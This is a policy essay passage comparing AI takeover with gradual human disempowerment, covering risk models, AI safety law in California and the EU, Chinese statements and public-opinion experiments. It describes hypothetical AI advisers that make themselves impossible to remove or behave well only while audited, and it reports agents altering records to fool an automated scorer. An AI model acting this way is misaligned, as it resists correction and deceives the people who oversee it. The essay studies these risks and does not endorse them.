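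One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* raised a more basic objection in a comment. AI that could do every job could also make weapons, so it would already be dangerous. The reader therefore found it odd to imagine the technology stopping exactly where a few owners could safely live off it. This objection doesn't defeat Drago and Laine's argument about incentives, because a government could start neglecting its citizens well before AI could do every job. But their picture of a permanent aristocracy of AI owners assumes that the owners stay in control, which contradicts the takeover account.

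### Whether models of takeover leave out accumulation

If one danger can lead to another, an estimate that covers only sudden takeover may be too low. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the estimate by asking how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
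- Alignment: powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Someone who gives each a 50 per cent chance of working, assuming that the earlier ones have failed, should put the chance of destruction at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance of destruction is about 66 per cent, and if each has a 90 per cent chance, it is one in ten thousand.

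Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction. They do not count "mere loss of control", in which AI systems rule but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. This definition treats a comfortable population with no say over its future as having survived, so the calculation leaves out much of what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

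In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2025) applies Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks and finds a further gap, arguing that the model suits only the decisive kind. Even if a technical plateau stopped AI from improving, companies and governments could keep building it into everything until a shock caused society to collapse.

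Her example is a financial crisis in which banks had gradually reduced the cash they kept before the crash. Suppose ten banks each hold £10 million and one of them suddenly needs £30 million. It can borrow the rest from the others. This still works if every bank has cut its cash to £4 million, because together they hold £40 million. At £2 million each, they have only £20 million, and the bank fails. Nothing visibly goes wrong as each bank's cash falls from £10 million to £4 million, so nobody tightens the rules. Hospitals that lend one another doctors who can work without AI could run short of them in the same way.

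Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the likeliest causes of a ban on AI research. In their example, a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030, so nobody bans the research, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. An accident in 2030 might have led to a ban that saved everyone. Vredenburgh points out that with accumulative risk, the first obvious accident may come only after society has become too fragile to survive it.

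Vredenburgh doubts that caution would help much either. The precautionary principle, roughly, forbids policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Suppose the limit is a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and a government approves a hundred AI systems, each of which adds a 0.1 per cent chance. Every approval is far below the limit, but together they create a risk of about 9.5 per cent. It is unclear from the principle whether to judge each approval separately or all hundred together.

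Cappelen and colleagues reply that the ideal version of the principle would take future years into account. This year's approval makes next year's more likely, because AI is harder to remove once society relies on it, and at some point the total risk crosses the limit. They accept that real governments might not act this way. They also point out that AI systems might gather power gradually and then destroy humanity all at once.

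They also defend the model itself, which covers thousands of years. If fairly weak AI drove humanity to extinction over centuries, they would not call that a technical plateau. This keeps the model consistent, but the first estimate must then exclude such futures from the chance of a plateau. Someone who gave a technical plateau a 50 per cent chance was probably thinking only about whether AI would stop improving. If half of those futures still contained AI capable of slowly ruining society, the chance of a safe plateau would be 25 per cent. With the other figures unchanged, the risk would rise from 6.25 to about 9.4 per cent. The model can therefore include harm that accumulates, but a reader who estimates the probabilities with a robot uprising in mind will leave it out.

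### Each danger as a route to the other

The gradual loss of human influence would make a takeover easier. It would give AI systems access to money, weapons and records that they would otherwise have to steal, and it would remove the people who might stop them. When OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026, a person could still end the run by hand. A ministry whose last qualified engineer had retired might have nobody who could do that.

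The gradual erosion of human influence could also make a takeover less likely. If people used many systems from different developers, a rebellious one might face others that still did as their owners asked. Small failures along the way could alarm the public while people could still do without the technology. It is therefore clearer that erosion would help an attempted takeover succeed than that it would make an attempt more likely.

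A takeover could look like a gradual loss of influence. Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order and find that nobody carries it out. They have lost control without a battle, and they depend on the same automated institutions to respond. He thinks similar "bloodless revolutions" could happen if influence-seeking systems worked within the law.

For example, an AI adviser might recommend that a ministry let it schedule inspections, then choose contractors, then draft the rules for replacing AI advisers. The minister signs each order, and each order saves money. If the adviser recommended these changes because they were the best way to do its job, this is a case of people gradually losing influence. If it was trying to make itself impossible to remove, this is a takeover, even though every step was legal and the minister could have refused.

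The documents would be identical in both cases, so an auditor would have to vary the choices put to the adviser. The auditor could give it a hundred scenarios in which a human office or a rival system would plainly do the work better. An adviser that only wanted the work done well would recommend handing it over in nearly all of them. One that repeatedly found reasons to keep the work would deserve suspicion, although an adviser that recognised the test might recommend giving up power until the audit was over.

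## How each account affects research, law and public opinion

If a ministry suspects that its AI adviser is making itself impossible to remove, it can test the adviser for hidden aims and keep enough trained officials to manage without it. The minister will spend most of the budget on tests if they mainly fear a takeover, or on officials if they mainly fear a gradual loss of influence. Research funders and legislators face the same choice on a larger scale.

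### Two sets of recommendations

People who fear a takeover want more alignment research, better ways of looking inside models, and tests of how agents behave when there is no sign that anyone is watching. Many also want limits on how fast companies build stronger systems, and the less they trust the tests, the stricter the limits they want. In *The Problem* (2024), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. Anyone who agrees will want nobody to build it, since even a good test might miss the one system that causes the catastrophe.

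None of this would stop firms from replacing people with AI that works well, so Kulveit and colleagues recommend different measures. Researchers would measure how much influence people still have, for instance by tracking their share of the economy's income. Governments would reserve some decisions for humans, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI profits to support people and pay for human work in important sectors. Democratic institutions would also need to become faster and sturdier, so that officials have less reason to bypass them.

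Mowshowitz writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knows of no good solution and that every known option seems horrible. One difficulty is that competition penalises whoever adopts such an option first. These options may therefore need an international agreement, as may limits on AI development.

The two programmes support each other in some places and conflict in others.

| Measure | Takeover | Gradual loss of influence | Power concentration |
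|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Lowers the risk | Makes AI more reliable, so firms may replace people sooner | May give a ruler more obedient machines |
| Keeping the strongest models at a few secure sites | Probably lowers the risk | Has little direct effect | Raises the risk |
| Keeping staff who can work without AI | Makes recovery easier | Lowers the risk | Leaves people who can refuse orders |
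| Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income | Has little effect | Lowers the risk if voters still control the tax | Spreads money but makes people depend on the state |
| Slowing development everywhere | Gives researchers time | Gives institutions time | Depends on who enforces the limit |

Staff who can work without AI are useful whichever account is right, because they could keep a waterworks running if its software rebelled or it had a dispute with its supplier. Slowing AI development also helps with both dangers. In *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, Nicolas Miailhe of the association AI Safety Connect argues that a slower race would leave time to share AI's benefits and narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. Miailhe thinks the United States and China would have to agree first, because other countries have little reason to slow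 down while either refuses.

Using AI to supervise AI is a less obvious source of conflict. Nobody can read 70,000 messages between agents as they arrive, so a company that fears a takeover will want an AI monitor to do it. But staff who never read the messages will eventually lose the ability to judge whether the monitor is working. The company could have them read a random 1 per cent, or 700 messages, to stay in practice and check the monitor independently.

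### Central control and the risk of a coup

The hardest conflict is over who should be allowed to have powerful AI. Suppose a government can let ten companies build it or move all the work to one heavily guarded national project. Each project has a 2 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, independently of the others. The chance that someone uses AI to seize power is 10 per cent with one project but 1 per cent with ten, because rivals could resist. These numbers are invented, but the decision depends on the real values of these probabilities.

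| | One project | Ten projects |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover, if the chance is 2% per project | 2% | 18.3% |
| Takeover or coup | 11.8% | 19.1% |
| Takeover, if the chance is 0.2% per project | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Takeover or coup | 10.2% | 3.0% |

Two people who agree about coups can recommend opposite policies if they disagree about how likely each project is to lose control of its AI. If the chance is 2 per cent per project, a single project is safer than ten. If it is 0.2 per cent, ten projects are much safer, because a coup is then the main danger.

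The result also depends on whether the projects would fail independently. Amodei warned that models could go wrong together because companies train them in similar ways. If either all ten projects failed or none did, ten would carry no more risk of takeover than one, and the total risk would be about 3 per cent even at the higher figure. But ten companies racing one another might each take less care, which would raise the risk per project.

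*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sensibly lists AI takeover and mechanisms that concentrate power as separate challenges, because a government that thinks only about takeover will see no danger in centralising AI development. A single project could reduce that danger by dividing authority. The computers could stay at one site while legislators, judges and outside inspectors each held a veto over military use, and several organisations could search the models for secret loyalties. This would lower the risk of a coup without spreading the technology. But it would work only while those people understood what they were approving, so even a plan to prevent takeovers and coups must also prevent the slow loss of human competence.

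### What California and the European Union have adopted

Legislators have concentrated on AI systems that escape control. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk" and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

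A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading "the control of its frontier developer or user".

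The definition covers an agent that escapes and steals $2 billion, but not a gradual loss of influence. If a hundred insurers adopted the same model and each wrongly refused $20 million in claims, customers would also lose $2 billion, but not in a single incident, and the model would not have evaded anyone. A state whose officials approved every law their AI drafted might suffer no deaths or property damage.

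Developers must also report some smaller incidents within 15 days, including a loss of control that injures even one person and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face may or may not qualify. The agents altered records to trick an automated scorer during a test of hacking, not deception, but a lawyer could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor.

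California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and their developers. It does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

The European Union's code of practice is broader. Independent experts drafted the code, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, but not Meta. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

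Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, self-replication and "power-seeking behaviour".

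This definition sets no minimum number of deaths and isn't limited to single incidents, so a slow loss of control could count, but only if it is control of a model that is lost. Suppose a city can cancel its contract with any AI supplier but can't run its waterworks without hiring another. The definition wouldn't cover this case, because the city still controls every model it uses, even though it can no longer manage without AI.

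The code's signatories must also look for other risks, such as "risks from concentration of power" and risks to democratic processes and economic security. They accept that they should consider how quickly people are adopting AI. A company could use these passages to study the gradual loss of influence, but it is under little pressure to do so. The code covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and each company assesses its own models. If twenty companies each supplied a twentieth of the AI that replaced a country's workers, each could honestly report a small effect. A developer also cannot make a hospital keep training its doctors.

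Researchers often use "loss of control" more broadly than these laws do. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply it to everything from AI that quickly copies itself out of its developer's computers to gradual disempowerment. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that neither the Californian law nor the EU code defines the term fully enough to guide consistent oversight. It finds that most existing frameworks concentrate on misalignment in the model itself. For AI used inside a company, the paper defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the changes AI makes to the company's code. Well-behaved AI could cause this by writing more code than engineers could read.

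More laws like California's may follow. In the US Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have introduced an AI Risk Evaluation Act, which also addresses loss of control (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). But experts disagree about whether and when AI systems that actively undermine human control will become a significant risk, according to the House of Lords Library, which briefs British legislators.

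Legislators may prefer to focus on the risk of machines seeking control because they can hold a developer responsible if its model escapes, whereas nobody in particular is responsible when a thousand firms stop hiring. Measures against the gradual loss of influence would fit more naturally into tax law, labour law and government purchasing rules. Someone who looks only at AI safety laws may therefore underestimate what a country is doing about this loss.

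### Which danger Chinese authorities describe

The Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an unusually direct warning in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on governing AI worldwide (青原, 2026). 青原 writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals humans did not expect and even threaten human survival. The author wants monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI under human control.

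This is the takeover account. The essay complains about unequal power among countries, not about citizens losing influence over their own institutions. According to World Bank figures in the essay, a few developed countries have 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital, while most developing countries have little say in the rules. The essay comes closest to the erosion account when it warns that AI command systems leave armies less time to decide, so a machine's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict.

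The China analyst Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). The journal's website repeated the warning eleven days later (求是网, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*, 2026), so it was probably not an oversight, though some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The essay does not call for slower development. The AI safety framework that China issued in September also names loss of control as a risk, according to Miailhe.

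On 20 November, four days after the essay appeared, President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. This would help with both dangers, because an officer who must approve a strike can stop a rogue system, and the army still depends on people. But it would achieve little if the officer had no time to question the target.

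### Whether takeover stories distract from present harms

Critics who call talk of takeover a sales pitch often add that it distracts the public from harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this second claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The February and June experiments were in the United States, and half the participants in the May experiment were British.

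Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI could cause and, in later experiments, also how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

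Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In February, participants who read them rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing such harms.

The best evidence for distraction came in May, when participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of 69 tests would be expected to look statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level even if headlines had no effect on anyone. After they corrected for the number of tests, the May result narrowly missed significance. In the larger June experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction,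 which could easily be chance.

The experiments are good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make readers stop caring about biased software, but they don't rule out other kinds of distraction. Participants could rate every danger as highly as they liked, whereas newspapers have limited space on the front page and parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings. If editors replaced reports on unfair welfare software with reports on extinction, the public would hear less about present harms even if no reader cared less about them. The experiments also used only five headlines, which is weak evidence about the effect of years of news coverage.

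In June, participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. They did not necessarily favour the erosion account, because the present harms included bias, misinformation and job losses, which people can often reverse. Someone may also worry about losing a job without having a view on whether humanity will permanently lose influence.

Surveys of experts can be just as hard to interpret. Hoes and Gilardi cite one in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Readers can't tell from that figure whether respondents were imagining a rebellion, a war or a slow decline.

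The erosion account has begun to reach a wide audience. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* covered the familiar warnings about AI's threat to humanity. In October, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced readers to gradual disempowerment, which one researcher called "a civilization-scale problem". The headline suggests the editors expected the idea to be new to most readers. A non-profit that supports news coverage of AI funds the reporter's fellowship, so the article is only weak evidence that editors or the public wanted the subject covered, and it doesn't show how many readers were convinced.

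Krueger has suggested that outsiders accept the erosion account more readily than the takeover account. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to receive a takeover story, an erosion story or no story. They could then ask everyone to divide £100 between testing AI systems, keeping trained staff and reducing present harms. A fixed budget would make participants choose between these priorities, which they would not have to do if they rated each one separately. Asking them again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

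The results would help campaigners choose which account to promote, but would not show which is true. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study rated AI as more dangerous after reading five headlines, although AI itself had not changed.
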